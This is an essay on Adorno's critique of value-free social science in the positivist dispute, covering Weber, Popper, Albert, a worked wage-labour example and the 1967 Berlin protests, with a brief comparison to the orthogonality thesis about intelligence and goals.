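# Adorno on totality and value-free description: whether his critique ties intelligence to goals

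## Value freedom, the German dispute of the 1960s, and Adorno's introduction

The positivist dispute (*Positivismusstreit*) was a controversy of the 1960s among German-speaking sociologists and philosophers about how to study society, and whether social science can avoid judging the society it studies. Karl Popper, a Vienna-born philosopher of science, and Hans Albert, a German philosopher who took up his ideas, defended critical rationalism, the view that knowledge grows when people propose solutions to problems and then try to refute them. Their opponents were Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) and his younger colleague Jürgen Habermas. Adorno was a philosopher and sociologist of the Frankfurt School, whose members drew on Hegel and Marx for a critical theory of society. *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (1976), by Adorno, Albert and colleagues, collects the main texts and is a translation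 of a German volume of 1969. In his long introduction to that volume, Adorno argued that every social fact is shaped by the society it belongs to, and that a science which describes such facts without judging them helps to keep that society as it is.

The second claim is directed against a rule that Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology, laid down in the years before and during the First World War. Critics often attack a cruder version of it.

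### Weber's rule

Value freedom, in Weber's sense, is the rule that scientists, when doing empirical science, should state what is the case and not what ought to be. The rule rests on the fact-value distinction, the logical claim that statements of fact and judgements of value differ in kind, so that no value judgement follows from facts alone. Whether professors may voice their political views in lectures is a separate question. Weber thought science could not settle it because it was a question of values, and he himself believed professors should keep their politics out of lectures.

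Weber stated the doctrine in two essays. He wrote *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* in 1904, when he became one of three editors of a social science journal, the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft und Sozialpolitik*, and wanted contributors to know its standards. *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* followed in 1917. Edward Shils (1949) recounts in his foreword to *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, an English collection of Weber's essays, that patriotic professors were then lending the authority of their subjects to political causes, and that Weber reworked the 1917 essay from a memorandum he had written some four years earlier for the Verein für Sozialpolitik, an association for social reform.

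The Verein's members had quarrelled over value judgements since their Vienna meeting of 1909. According to David Frisby's introduction to the English translation of the 1969 volume, the economist Gustav Schmoller believed in objective value judgements and hoped ethics would become an empirical science, while Weber replied that values are in permanent conflict and that scientists can study their existence but not their validity. One result was a separate German Sociological Association, which first met in 1910 and hosted Popper and Adorno half a century later.

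Weber accepted that scientists bring values to their work. In 1904 he argued that reality is endless. Nobody could fully describe even a single act of exchange, let alone list all its causes, so every investigator has to pick out a part worth knowing, based on its bearing on what he values. Exchange had the same general features in antiquity as it has now, but an economist studies modern exchange because it has become a foundation of modern culture, and he could not learn from any economic law that this matters. Weber called this value-relevance, a term he took from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert. In the 1917 essay he complained that opponents still treated the choice of subject as an objection to his position. He thought it was not an objection, because values settle which question a scientist asks, while evidence settles the answer. Showing only that interests guide research therefore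 does not refute his account of value freedom.

He also thought that ends could be discussed. Given an end, scientists can find out whether a proposed means would achieve it and what else the means would bring about, so the person choosing can see what he would have to give up among the other things he values. They can show that an end is out of reach under present conditions. They can also trace someone's particular judgements back to the ultimate standards behind them and test whether those standards are consistent with one another.

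Weber's best example is the convinced syndicalist, a revolutionary who believes in the direct action of trade unions. A sociologist might prove to him that his action will not improve the position of the workers and will strengthen reactionary forces. But if the syndicalist acts to keep a certain attitude alive in himself and others, he can carry on despite the proof without making a mistake of fact or logic. The sociologist's work is done once he has put the position into its most consistent form and investigated its preconditions and consequences.

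Weber left the choice of ultimate ends to the conscience of the person who acts. "An empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do," he wrote in 1904. His test for separating science from value judgment was that a sound proof in social science must convince even a reader who shares none of the author's ideals ("a Chinese," in the idiom of the time). Such a reader can accept the whole analysis of an ideal, including its implications and what pursuing it would sacrifice, and still reject the ideal.

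Weber said that moral indifference has no connection with scientific objectivity, and he denied that a compromise between parties is any truer than the extremes. He thought science should question what convention treats as self-evident. He would therefore have let an anarchist teach law, because someone who does not share the assumptions of the legal order may see problems in them that others miss.

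Weber also saw that neutrality can serve the powerful. He wrote in 1917 that a lecturer can push a preference very hard by "letting the facts speak for themselves", and that a falsely neutral professor who speaks for the dominant interests has better prospects of promotion. Even a technical-looking word can hide a judgement. Weber considered whether the Mormons who settled around the Salt Lake were better "adapted" to it than the few Indians who had lived there before. He answered that the two groups were adapted equally well or equally badly in every empirical meaning of the word, and that anyone who ranks one above the other has brought in a value.

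Weber had already said much of what one might expect Adorno to say against him, but he held that false neutrality is no argument against genuine neutrality. To answer him, Adorno has to show that genuine neutrality, even when practiced honestly, has the same effect as false neutrality.

### From the Tübingen session to the 1969 volume

In October 1961 the German Sociological Association held a working session in Tübingen on the logic of the social sciences. Popper presented twenty-seven theses and Adorno replied. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, who wrote up the discussion, regretted that it lacked the intensity warranted by the real differences. He remarked that, on a superficial view, the two speakers could have seemed to agree. Their allies had a sharper exchange. Habermas criticised the analytical theory of science in 1963, in a volume for Adorno's sixtieth birthday. Albert answered in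 1964 with "The Myth of Total Reason", Habermas replied the same year, and Albert responded in 1965 with "Behind Positivism's Back?". In 1969 Luchterhand published these pieces as a book, with much additional material by Adorno.

The volume is lopsided. In the 1976 English edition, Adorno's introduction fills the first 67 pages. His 1957 essay on sociology and empirical research, which predates the dispute, takes the next nineteen. Popper's theses, which began the dispute, start only on page 87 and run to eighteen pages, as does Adorno's reply. Dahrendorf's remarks and the four papers by Habermas and Albert follow, then an essay by Harald Pilot on Habermas's philosophy of history, and finally five pages by Albert. The translation adds "Reason or Revolution?", Popper's 1970 review of the German volume.

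Albert called his five-page complaint "A Short Surprised Postscript to a Long Introduction". Frisby reports that Adorno's additions provoked the postscript, and that Albert was dismayed at the form the volume had taken. His dismay is easy to understand. Leaving out Popper's later review, Adorno has 104 of 287 pages and Popper has eighteen, and readers meet Adorno's verdict on the controversy before they read anything by the people he judges. The complaint seems justified as a matter of fairness, but it has no bearing on whether the introduction is right.

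### Why Adorno called Popper and Albert positivists

Nobody in the dispute accepted the name "positivist." Dahrendorf spoke of a "third man" in the debate, and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens compared it to *Hamlet* without the prince. Popper had good grounds for refusing the name. To him, positivism meant the logical positivism of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience can verify it. He had never belonged to the Circle, and he had replaced verification with falsification, arguing that a theory is scientific if observation could refute it.

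In his first footnote, Adorno concedes that both men keep their distance from logical positivism, but says his reasons for calling them positivists will become clear. He uses the word broadly, for any view that makes scientific method the measure of all knowledge. The core of positivism, he says, is the priority of formal logic. This puts its critic in an awkward position, because he has to argue by the rules of logic while asking whether those rules are the final authority. Adorno adds that positivists take science to be independent of the society in which people practise it, and that they treat facts as fundamental, whereas he sees them as a product of society.

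This fits Popper quite well in one respect. He held that the natural sciences and the humanities share the same method, conjecture and refutation, and unity of method is the first of the three tenets of positivism listed by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. But the remark about bedrock fits him badly. Following the philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach, Frisby observes that both sides rejected collecting facts without theory. He also finds that Adorno's introduction criticizes a naive positivism that hardly any of the disputants defended, though it may have survived in much working social science.

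Adorno offered "scientistic" as a milder word that Popper might accept, but it was no better chosen. Popper used "scientism" for the aping of what people mistake for the method of science, and he made the same charge against those who relied on that mistake to separate the humanities from science.

The looseness of the label weakens Adorno's argument. An objection to a pollster who only tabulates answers may not apply to Popper, and it applies to Weber only if it also holds for a scientist who knows that values guided his choice of question.

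### Totality, mediation, reification, ideology

Adorno uses "totality" to mean society as a system of dependence that shapes its members and every fact about them, though it is not itself an observable fact. A baker who bakes for love of bread rather than profit still has to charge enough to cover his flour and rent, because his supplier and landlord are under the same pressure. If he ignores that pressure, he loses the shop, yet he cannot observe it directly as he can his oven. Adorno claims that anyone who does not respect the law of exchange is ruined, whatever his motives. He also writes that a liberated mankind would not be a totality, so the concept already includes a negative judgement of the society it describes.

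Mediation means that something which looks independent is what it is only through something else, here society as a whole. One of Adorno's examples is the workers' party that turns into a bureaucracy. Formal sociologists, who study types of social relation in the abstract, attribute this to the nature of organisation itself. Adorno agrees that it happens but places the cause outside the party. The party has to assert itself within a system that works through large organisations, and so it becomes a large organisation itself.

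Reification is the treatment of relations between people as if they were fixed things. Suppose a sociologist sorts a population by prestige. He can treat prestige as something people have in varying amounts, like height, or he can derive it from relations of domination between classes, which people could in principle abolish along with the prestige. Adorno argues that this apparently methodological choice decides whether the finding appears changeable. This is close to Weber's point about the word "adapted". But a follower of Weber would add that whether prestige could disappear is itself a question of fact, and that showing it could disappear does not establish that anyone should abolish it. Adorno needs to answer this objection, and the definition of reification does not do so.

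Ideology is false consciousness that a society produces and that helps to keep it as it is. Suppose a man loses his job in a slump, along with thousands of others, and concludes that he was not good enough. His belief is ideology if competing for jobs has led him to see his fate as his own doing, and if the belief keeps him from asking about the slump. A simple mistake about the unemployment rate would not be ideology. Adorno says that using the concept requires telling illusion from essence, or how a society appears from how it works, and he thinks that positivists have given up this distinction. They can fairly reply that someone who claims to see behind appearances owes others a way of checking what he sees. Albert complained that Adorno's appeal to totality offers no such check, because Adorno never made clear what depends on what.

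### Social science or reason as such

Weber needs facts that a scientist can establish first and evaluate afterwards, or not at all. Adorno denies that anyone can separate facts from society in this way, because the investigator belongs to the society he investigates and his knowledge is part of its workings. Adorno also uses one of Popper's own principles against him. Popper holds that criticism consists in removing contradictions from what we think we know. Adorno concludes that criticism must extend to society when the contradiction lies in society itself and not only in our account of it. On this view, a scientist who described such a society correctly would already have begun to criticise it.

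If Adorno is right, perhaps all that follows is that social science cannot be indifferent to ends, because it studies people with purposes and conflicts, and the social scientist is one of them. That would be a serious objection to Weber, but it would not apply to reasoning in general. A chemist or a chess player could still be both brilliant and indifferent to ends. Adorno sometimes makes a stronger claim, however. He treats instrumental reason, which takes ends as given and looks only for means, as a stunted form of reason that needs to reflect on itself. If that is correct, then perhaps reason as such cannot be indifferent to ends, and a mind that reasoned well enough could not hold just any goal.

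The orthogonality thesis, proposed by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on the risks of advanced AI, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. It resembles Weber's doctrine, since on both views reason can assess means but leaves ultimate ends open. But Weber's claim is about what scientists can prove, while Bostrom's is about which minds could exist. Even if someone proved that some end is right, a clever agent might still pursue another. And even if no such proof is possible, an agent's goals might still change as its abilities grow.

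Adorno died some four decades before Bostrom stated the thesis, so any argument from Adorno against Bostrom is a reconstruction. It has to start from what Adorno says about society, and the question is whether anything he establishes there about facts and values applies to intelligence in general or only to people who study the society they live in.

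## Wage labour as equal exchange: what totality and mediation mean

Adorno took his main illustration of totality from Karl Marx. A worker sells a day's labour at the going rate and neither side cheats, yet sales of this kind divide a society into people who own workshops and people who work in them. "Exchange takes place justly and unjustly," Adorno writes in the introduction. He leaves the economics to Marx and gives no figures, so the figures below are invented, following the argument of the first volume of *Capital* (1867).

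### A day in a coat factory

Suppose that every good sells at a price proportional to the labour needed to make it, including the labour in its materials, and that each hour adds $20 to the price. This is the labour theory of value in its simplest form. A seamstress makes coats for eight hours. The cloth, thread and wear on the sewing machine come to $240, and her work adds $160, so the coats sell for $400. Her wage is $100, which buys the food, rent and clothing she needs to come back the next morning. Those goods take five hours to make. The owner has spent $340, so he keeps $60, the price of three hours' labour.

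By market rules, each of these sales is an equal exchange. The cloth merchant gets the price of the cloth, and the customer gets $400 worth of coats. Marx's distinction between labour power, the ability to work, and the labour someone does with it explains why the wage is fair by the same standard. The seamstress sells a day of her labour power for what it costs to keep her fit for work, and the owner gets eight hours of sewing. So she works eight hours and can buy the product of five. After a five-day week, she has spent her wages and he is $300 richer. He can buy another machine, while she still has only her labour power to sell. This is what Adorno means when he writes that the principle of exchange, once it extends to living labour, turns into the inequality of classes.

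A statistician could accurately record all the wages, hours and prices in this story, and anyone could then find the $60 by subtraction. The record would not explain where the $60 came from, and two economists who agree on every figure can explain it differently. A Marxist will call it three hours of unpaid labour. Another economist will call it payment for the use of the machine, or for the risk and the wait, since the owner pays wages on Friday for coats that may not sell until winter.

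The payslip lists eight hours at $12.50, as though the owner had paid for each of them. Marx compared the wage worker with a serf, who spent some days on his own strip of land and others on his lord's, and so could see where work for himself ended and work for the lord began. In the coat factory, nothing marks such a change after the fifth hour. Adorno generalises the point, calling it a law of society that its decisive structures do not become visible without theory. His example is the inequality in supposedly equal exchange.

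Adorno distinguishes between essence and appearance. In wage labour, the appearance is a contract between equals, and the essence is the relation between classes that such contracts maintain. He holds to Hegel's principle that essence must appear, so we have to look for it in payslips and prices, not in some world behind them. He calls this hidden essence "non-essence" (in German *Unwesen*, which also means mischief) and does not revere it.

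Popper would have agreed that the record needs a theory. In his review of the German volume, he points out that he had taught for decades that theory enters into every observation. The two sides differed over how to choose between two theories that fit the same record.

### From the wage to the whole

The seamstress's sewing would look much the same on film if she were making a coat for her daughter. She is a wage worker because somebody else owns the machine and the coats, and because she would have no income without the wage. This is an example of mediation. Adorno says that nobody can know what a worker is without knowing what capitalist society is. He adds that capitalist society is no more elementary than the workers are, so one cannot start from either and build up the other. He is arguing against the habit of treating the simplest things as the most real, which he traces to Descartes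 and finds again in the early Wittgenstein.

The wage also doesn't depend on who she is. If she leaves, someone else sits down at the machine for $100 a day and the accounts stay the same. Adorno argues that the market turned people into interchangeable units before sociologists did, though critics often blame sociologists for it. To exchange bread for coats, or either for a day's work, people must treat unlike things as amounts of the same thing, whether or not they think about it. The owner makes coats because they sell, and keeping people warm is a by-product, so a person who is cold and has no money does not get one. In his 1957 essay on empirical research, Adorno calls exchange value a mere configuration of the mind compared with the usefulness of the thing, but one that rules over human needs.

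Suppose next that the owner pays his seamstress the full $160 and has nothing left over. His rivals, who keep $60 a day from each worker, buy faster machines and sell their coats for $380, and he loses his customers. The well-meaning baker would lose his shop under the same pressure. Totality is real here as a constraint on the owner. Adorno credits the French sociologist Émile Durkheim with seeing that people encounter society as something that resists them, though he thinks it one-sided to make this the essence of the social.

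According to Adorno, the same constraint is also an illusion, in that people take it for something like the weather, which they cannot change. An owner who says the market leaves him no choice is right as long as he acts alone. But the market consists of what owners, workers and customers do, and together they can act differently. If a law limits the working day to seven hours in every coat factory, all the owners bear a cost that no owner could have borne alone, and the profit falls from $60 to $40 without ruining anyone.

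It follows that totality is nothing over and above wages, prices and contracts. Adorno says both that the facts are not identical with totality and that totality does not exist beyond them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who saw the colleges and libraries and then asked where the university was. Someone who toured every factory and shop and then asked to see society would make the same mistake. But Ryle's university is only the way its parts are organised, whereas Adorno also needs totality to explain why the generous owner goes out of business.

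This is why Adorno calls totality a critical category. People who controlled their dependence on each other would no longer live in a totality, though they would still need the bread and coats that others make. So Adorno gives social laws the form "since–must" rather than "if–then". For example, since owners compete, they must hold wages down. This law would no longer apply once people were free.

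Adorno did not think that experts could bring this about by planning. A society completely controlled by sociologists, he writes, would be as unfree as ever, and the scientists would end up allied with powerful cliques. This is a shrewd warning, but it leaves him with no account of how a free economy would work. Somebody would still have to take the night shift at the power station, for example. If every large society needs some compulsion to get such work done, then "totality" applies to all of them and can't be used to criticise any one in particular.

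The standard behind the criticism is also open to question. Adorno wants immanent critique, which measures a thing against its own claim, and he says the consequences of exchange refute its claim to equivalence. A defender of the market can answer that the seamstress was promised $100 for a day's work and got it, and that nobody promised her equal wealth. To find a broken promise, Adorno has to turn to a larger idea, the modern concept of society as an association of free and independent people who have joined together for a better life. He finds this concept in the old theories of a social contract, which he considers historically inaccurate but useful as a reminder of it.

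The seamstress's position falls short by that standard, but the standard now comes from a political ideal. Weber's imagined reader, who shares none of the author's ideals, could accept every step of the analysis and still not care about the standard.

### Albert: unclear, untestable and perhaps trivial

Albert aimed his objections mainly at Habermas, who had opened his 1963 essay with a passage of Adorno's on totality. Habermas explained that a totality in the dialectical sense is neither an organism that is more than the sum of its parts nor a class that can be defined by listing its members. Albert replied that this excluded two meanings without saying what the term does mean. He referred Habermas to Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science who had distinguished several concepts of a whole, and complained that Habermas had dismissed the analysis. Habermas also held that the difference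 between a totality and an ordinary system could not be stated in formal logic. Albert suspected a strategy of immunisation, which protects a concept from criticism by placing it beyond analysis.

In his Tübingen reply to Popper, Adorno admitted that probably no experiment could convincingly demonstrate that each social phenomenon depends on the totality. The charge that the claim is untestable rests on this admission. Albert blamed the claim's vagueness. He presumed it meant only that everything is somehow linked with everything else, and asked what method anyone could gain from that. He also asked Habermas how one identifies the basic dependencies of a whole society, and how a law about one unique historical process differs from a statement about a single case.

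In the coat factory, the wage could rise to $130 and the profit fall to $30, the seamstress could buy shares, or the owner could go bankrupt. None of these seems to count against the bare claim that the wage depends on the totality. It is hard to think of any wage or profit that the claim excludes.

Adorno answers that there are plausible reasons to appeal to totality, and that Albert's criterion applies only to individual phenomena, whereas totality is not a fact. This is a poor reply, because nobody has seen a gravitational field either, yet physicists test claims about it by its consequences for things they can see. The remark about experiments also misses Popper's position, since he did not believe that experiments could demonstrate any theory and asked instead what result would refute it.

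Adorno's second defence, in the Tübingen paper, is that some theories describe mechanisms behind the façade of society and contradict appearances so thoroughly that only further theory can criticise them. Popper could accept part of this, because he defended speculative ideas as long as people could criticise them. But this defence doesn't help when two theories both explain away the appearances and disagree with each other, as the two readings of the $60 do.

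Adorno answers the charge of triviality much better. He says that if "everything is linked with everything" is a bad abstraction, the abstraction belongs first to exchange and only then to anyone's thinking about it. If we take this seriously, the links are relations of exchange. The price of bread affects what a seamstress needs to live on, her wage affects the price of coats, and nobody can opt out of exchange and still eat. People in a medieval village were also linked in many ways, but through custom and a lord's commands. Adorno makes a related point in the 1957 essay, where he says that the concept of a society based on the division of labour is more general than that of capitalist society and reveals less about people's lives and what threatens them.

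However, this reply gives Albert the testable claim he had asked for. If food becomes cheaper and the goods the seamstress lives on take four hours to make instead of five, the theory implies that competition will push her wage towards $80. Researchers can check whether this happens or whether she and her colleagues keep their $100 and eat better. Adorno can escape the charge of triviality only by making claims that evidence could refute, and he then has no reason to exempt them from testing.

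The two men also disagreed about logic. In his postscript Albert observed that a "dialectical contradiction" which expresses a real antagonism may be entirely compatible with the principle of non-contradiction. The seamstress's wage supports his point. The exchange is equal in price but unequal in hours, and a thing can be equal in one respect and unequal in another without contradiction. Adorno had anticipated this objection. He says that even if the two halves of such a contradiction can be shown to refer to different things, the contradictory form expresses the object more sharply than a science that turns away from what is unsatisfactory in it. This has some merit as advice about writing, because a reader who meets the two statements in separate chapters may never notice that one contract produces both results, but it does not justify giving up the principle of non-contradiction.

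### Popper's two wholes and his translation

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper distinguished two meanings of "whole". It can mean the features that make a thing an organised structure rather than a heap, as a tune is more than a collection of notes. It can also mean all the properties of a thing, especially all the relations between its parts. Popper did not object to studying wholes in the first sense, but he thought nobody could study one in the second, because every description leaves something out. Weber had argued in 1904, for much the same reason, that investigators must choose what to describe.

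Adorno says that the social network has an infinite number of moments and that scientific rules can hardly capture it, but some pages later he says that totality, being a system, is closed and finite. The two statements are compatible if totality is a structure in Popper's sense. A grammar has a limited number of rules, though people can form endlessly many sentences with it. Similarly, the rules of wage labour might be few while the wages, quarrels and careers they shape are countless. On this reading, Popper's argument against complete inventories does not apply to Adorno. He does have to say which relations make up the structure, and he picks out exchange.

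Popper's other attack came in "Reason or Revolution?", published in 1970, a year after Adorno's death. Popper took a passage of Adorno's that Habermas had quoted and set out the German, a translation and a paraphrase in plain words in three columns. Adorno had written that societal totality has no life of its own above the things it unites. Popper's version is "Society consists of social relationships." Where Adorno says that totality produces and reproduces itself through its individual moments, Popper has social relationships that "somehow produce society". He then paraphrases Adorno as saying that one cannot separate society from co-operation and antagonism, since it consists of them, and that nobody can understand any of these relations without the totality of all the others. For Adorno's closing sentence, on the reciprocity of system and individual entity, Popper notes only that it repeats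 the previous thought. He calls the theory completely trivial rather than mistaken, and says that many others had put it forward, some of them better.

Popper's page is funny, and mostly fair to the sentences it quotes. But the passage as he prints it has an ellipsis in place of the one sentence that makes a disputable claim. There Adorno writes that many of the parts keep a relative independence which "primitive-total" societies do not know or do not tolerate. Just before the quoted lines, he makes two more claims that a person could deny. He says that by no means everything in a market society follows from its principle, and that such societies contain countless non-capitalist enclaves, including the family. The quoted sentences also never mention exchange, which gives totality its content, so it is no surprise that they sound empty.

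Popper's paraphrase also includes the claim, far from trivial, that nobody can understand one social relation without the totality of all the others. If that were true, nobody with a finite life would ever understand any social relation, because they would need the complete inventory that Popper had declared impossible in 1957. He should have called the claim false, and if his translation is accurate, that is a worse problem for Adorno than triviality. Adorno can avoid it by saying that one needs to know the structure and not every relation in it, but that qualification is missing from the sentence Popper translated.

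### If the labour theory of value is wrong

The coat factory example relies on the assumption that goods sell in proportion to the labour in them. Most economists today reject that assumption, and one well-known objection goes back to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's 1896 attack on Marx's system. Suppose a man in an oil refinery also works eight hours for $100 but uses up $900 worth of oil and equipment. If labour sets prices, his work adds $160 and his employer makes $60, just as the coat maker does. But the coat maker earned his $60 on an outlay of $340, a return of about 18 per cent, while the refiner spent $1,000, for a return of 6 per cent. Investors would move from refining to coats until the returns evened out. By then coats would sell for less than the labour in them implies, and refined oil for more. Marx knew this and tried to deal with it in the third volume of *Capital*,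 which Böhm-Bawerk thought contradicted the first.

If the labour theory of value is wrong about prices, we can still count hours. Whatever determines the price of a coat, the seamstress works eight hours and takes home goods that took other people five hours to make. But the gap no longer shows that anyone has taken something from her. In any economy that yields a surplus, making a ton of coal also uses up less than a ton of coal, and nobody calls that an injustice. The three hours might also go towards schools, pensions or new machines. Marx wrote in 1875 that even a co-operative society would have to make deductions for such things before sharing out the rest.

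The claim that the two people who sign the contract are in different positions does survive. The owner can leave a machine idle for a month, but a seamstress with no savings needs to eat this week and cannot hold out for better terms. An economist who accepts nothing in Marx can describe this as a difference in bargaining power, and can test it by asking whether wages rise when workers get unemployment benefit or have some land to fall back on. The difference also explains why the record of wages and prices is incomplete, since that record contains the bargain but not what would have happened to each side without it.

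Adorno's stronger argument is harder to defend. He wanted to derive class inequality from exchange itself, so that he could criticize exchange for failing to be equal, as it claims to be. But twenty seamstresses who each own a machine and have some savings could work for one another for a wage when orders are uneven, without classes necessarily arising. In the original factory, the inequality began with the ownership of the machine, before anyone exchanged anything. Adorno could reply that exchange makes small advantages grow, as the owner's extra $300 a week suggests. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how wealth accumulates and doesn't show a contradiction within the idea of equal exchange.

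### Relational conditions or a single system

The discussion so far has not separated two claims about totality. The modest claim is that social facts depend on relations, so a person is a wage worker, or a wage is high or low, only in relation to other people and what they own. The strong claim is that a single system determines all social facts. The coat factory example supports the modest claim but gives little support to the strong one.

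Adorno writes that everything social has a place in the totality, and that nobody can form a concept of anything social without reference to that totality. But he also criticises dialecticians who cling to the idea of a system and so lose sight of particular things, and he credits positivism with pointing out this danger. His remarks about enclaves such as the family suggest a position in between. The family does not follow from the principle of exchange, but it becomes what it is only in relation to the surrounding society.

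This middle position is plausible in some cases. If the seamstress's mother cooks and looks after the children, which would otherwise cost $30 a day, then a wage of $100 is enough only because the mother works unpaid. The family affects the wage without selling anything. But that is an empirical finding about families and wages, and the evidence could have shown otherwise. It does not show that families exist because capitalism needs them, and families existed long before factories. Adorno himself leaves open whether the system needs such enclaves to continue.

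Another case, from Adorno's discussion of essence and appearance, also fits the modest claim. Suppose a survey found that workers overwhelmingly no longer thought of themselves as workers. Adorno says this would not prove that the working class had disappeared, and that we would have to compare their answers with their position in production and whether they controlled the means of production. He is surely right. He also allows that if nobody knew any longer that he was a worker, the concept of a worker would itself change in some way. But the essence in this case consists of facts such as who owns the sewing machines, which anyone can look up in a property register without special access to the whole of society.

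Adorno relies on the strong claim elsewhere, as when he offers Marx's law of crisis as the model of a dialectical law. Marx derived recurring crises from a tendency of the rate of profit to fall. Adorno says that the system already prescribes the efforts of governments and firms to prevent these crises, and that such efforts may even carry out the law against the will of the people who make them. Both falling profits and measures that keep profits up then confirm the law, so Albert's suspicion of immunisation seems justified here. Adorno does say, tentatively, that the signs point to a slow inflationary collapse, and he deserves some credit for making a claim that could turn out wrong. Inflation rose steeply in the industrial countries during the 1970s and came down again in the 1980s, and capitalism did not collapse.

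The modest claim poses little threat to Weber's position. If a sociologist records the $100 but not who owns the machine or who can afford to wait, she omits facts about the wage, and her account will mislead people who think it is complete. Weber's rule allows her to include those facts. It also allows her to say that the contract falls short of the liberal ideal of an association of free and independent people, since she is only comparing the contract with that ideal.

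## Hostility to students in Berlin in 1967: explaining a single event

Adorno uses West Berliners' hostility towards protesting students in 1967 to show how a fact depends on the whole of society. He gives the example about a page of his introduction and names nobody, presumably because German readers in 1969 remembered what had happened.

### The shooting of Benno Ohnesorg

West Berlin lay inside East Germany, behind a wall that the East German government had built in 1961, and relied on American, British and French troops for protection. On 2 June 1967 the Shah of Iran came on a state visit, and students protested against him as a dictator. AStA der TH Darmstadt's *AStA Zeitung* (1987), a commemorative issue by the students' union of a technical university, reprints a chronology that students sympathetic to the protesters compiled within five days. According to it, supporters of the Shah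 beat demonstrators with placard poles outside the town hall while mounted police at first did nothing. In the evening some of the crowd outside the opera house threw tomatoes, eggs and stones, and someone seriously injured a policeman with a beer bottle.

Once the Shah was inside, the police cleared the pavement with truncheons and water cannon. At about half past eight, in a courtyard nearby, plainclothes detective Karl-Heinz Kurras shot Benno Ohnesorg, a 26-year-old student, in the head and killed him. Around the same time, a police loudspeaker falsely announced that demonstrators had stabbed an officer to death. Berlin students complained about the announcement in a flyer the next day (German History in Documents and Images, *Socialist Democratic Student Association Flyer on the Death of Benno Ohnesorg*, 1967).

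The mayor, Heinrich Albertz, blamed only the demonstrators. A court acquitted Kurras that November, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Benno Ohnesorgs Tod (2. Juni 1967)*. In 2009 researchers discovered that Kurras had been working for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. However, German History in Documents and Images' *The Death of Benno Ohnesorg (June 2, 1967)* notes that there is no evidence that he acted on its orders.

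Axel Springer's newspapers took the mayor's side. Pamperrien, Stallmann and colleagues (2017), in *1967*, quote the *B.Z.* as writing that whoever produces terror must put up with harsh treatment. *Bild* called Ohnesorg a victim of riots staged by political hooligans, and *Welt am Sonntag* reported that the police had shot a student in self-defence. But the left-liberal papers were more critical of the police, and some radio and television programmes questioned the authorities' actions.

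### From the slogans to the social order

Adorno rejects the explanation that the population reacted spontaneously to a group it thought was endangering a city in a precarious position. He objects that this does not account for the rage against an easily recognisable minority, which turned at once into physical violence. It also does not account for the most common complaints about students, that they demonstrated instead of working and squandered taxpayers' money. Neither complaint seems to have anything to do with the crisis.

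Adorno replaces this explanation with a longer chain of causes. The complaints resemble the slogans of the jingoistic press. The press appeals to anti-intellectualism and to a readiness to take out discontent with questionable conditions on the people who call them questionable. It confirms and strengthens these dispositions, but it would have little influence if many people did not already have them. The tension in Berlin may have helped to release them, but it was part of a wider international conflict, and tracing the causes far enough leads to society as a whole. Adorno adds that anyone who leaves society out will name false causes, which will benefit the dominant ideology.

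His remark about violence needs qualification, because the police and the Shah's supporters struck the blows on 2 June, not the general population of Berlin. A better example came on Christmas Eve, when a churchgoer hit the student leader Rudi Dutschke on the head with a crutch.

Two articles in the *AStA Zeitung* bear on whether the complaints had anything to do with Berlin. On 19 June a columnist in the weekly *Neue Welt* wrote that he would have advised Ohnesorg, who had died seventeen days earlier and whose wife was expecting a baby, to study, pass his exams and get a job, because the taxpayers were not there to support whole student families. The version of the column that the students reprinted never mentions Berlin or the Wall, which fits Adorno's account very well.

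The *B.Z.* of 3 June fits Adorno's explanation less well. The paper wrote that Berlin had a reputation as a hard-working city and that a minority was about to destroy it. It said the city belonged only to the decent people who had built it and got its economy going. To a reader who had cleared rubble after the war and stayed through the Soviet blockade of 1948–49, hard work had kept West Berlin alive. A complaint about idle students could therefore also express a fear for the city, and Adorno separates the two too quickly.

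The influence of the press is easier to investigate, although people disagreed even about the size of Springer's share. In a speech that October, Springer (1967) pointed out that he owned only five of the country's 160 independent newspapers, or seven with the Sunday papers. He anticipated the objection that circulation was what mattered, and it is a good objection. According to Bundestag figures, *Bild* alone sold 4.2 million copies a day in early 1967, out of 18 million for all daily papers. An April 1968 press report in the archive Papers Past gives Springer 65 to 70 per cent of the circulation of papers published in West Berlin, while Pamperrien and colleagues put his share of the market there at over 90 per cent.

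In *Political and Economic Attitudes of the Population of Berlin (August 1967)* (Schreiber, 1967), interviewers asked 1,001 West Berliners what they thought of students and of the clashes during the Shah's visit, whether they knew any students or policemen personally, and which newspapers they read. The archive's description lists the questions but gives no percentages. Someone with the data could compare readers of Springer papers with other people of the same age and schooling. If each person read one paper, at least 300 of the 1,001 read something else under the lower estimate of Springer's share, but only about 100 did under the higher one.

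If the *B.Z.* readers turned out to be no more hostile than the rest, that would count heavily against the press as a cause. If they were more hostile, we would still have to find out whether the paper had made them so or hostile people had bought it. Adorno thinks both happened, which is plausible, but he doesn't say in what proportion.

Researchers can study dispositions too. Adorno had co-written *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), which used a questionnaire to measure antidemocratic leanings. There was also plenty of discontent to redirect. In a poll that Pamperrien and colleagues cite, nearly 40 per cent of respondents thought West Germany was in an economic crisis and almost another 25 per cent expected one, although output had fallen by only 0.3 per cent and unemployment was just over 2 per cent. Schreiber's interviewers also asked about fear of a crisis, so one could check whether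 people who feared one were more hostile to students than others were.

If the Berliners who were hostile to students turned out to be contented, a defender of Adorno could reply that they had merely repressed their discontent, and then no answer would count against Adorno. Evidence cannot settle the question unless the defender specifies beforehand how to recognise discontent in someone who denies it.

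Comparisons could test the link to international politics. If the division of Germany contributed to the hostility, the hostility should have been stronger in West Berlin than in Munich, and stronger against students who attacked the Americans over Vietnam than against students who protested about canteen prices. In April 1967, students in Darmstadt held sit-ins because a canteen meal had gone up from 1.10 to 1.30 marks. If people told them, too, to stop demonstrating and get back to work, the explanation based on Berlin's precarious position would look weak.

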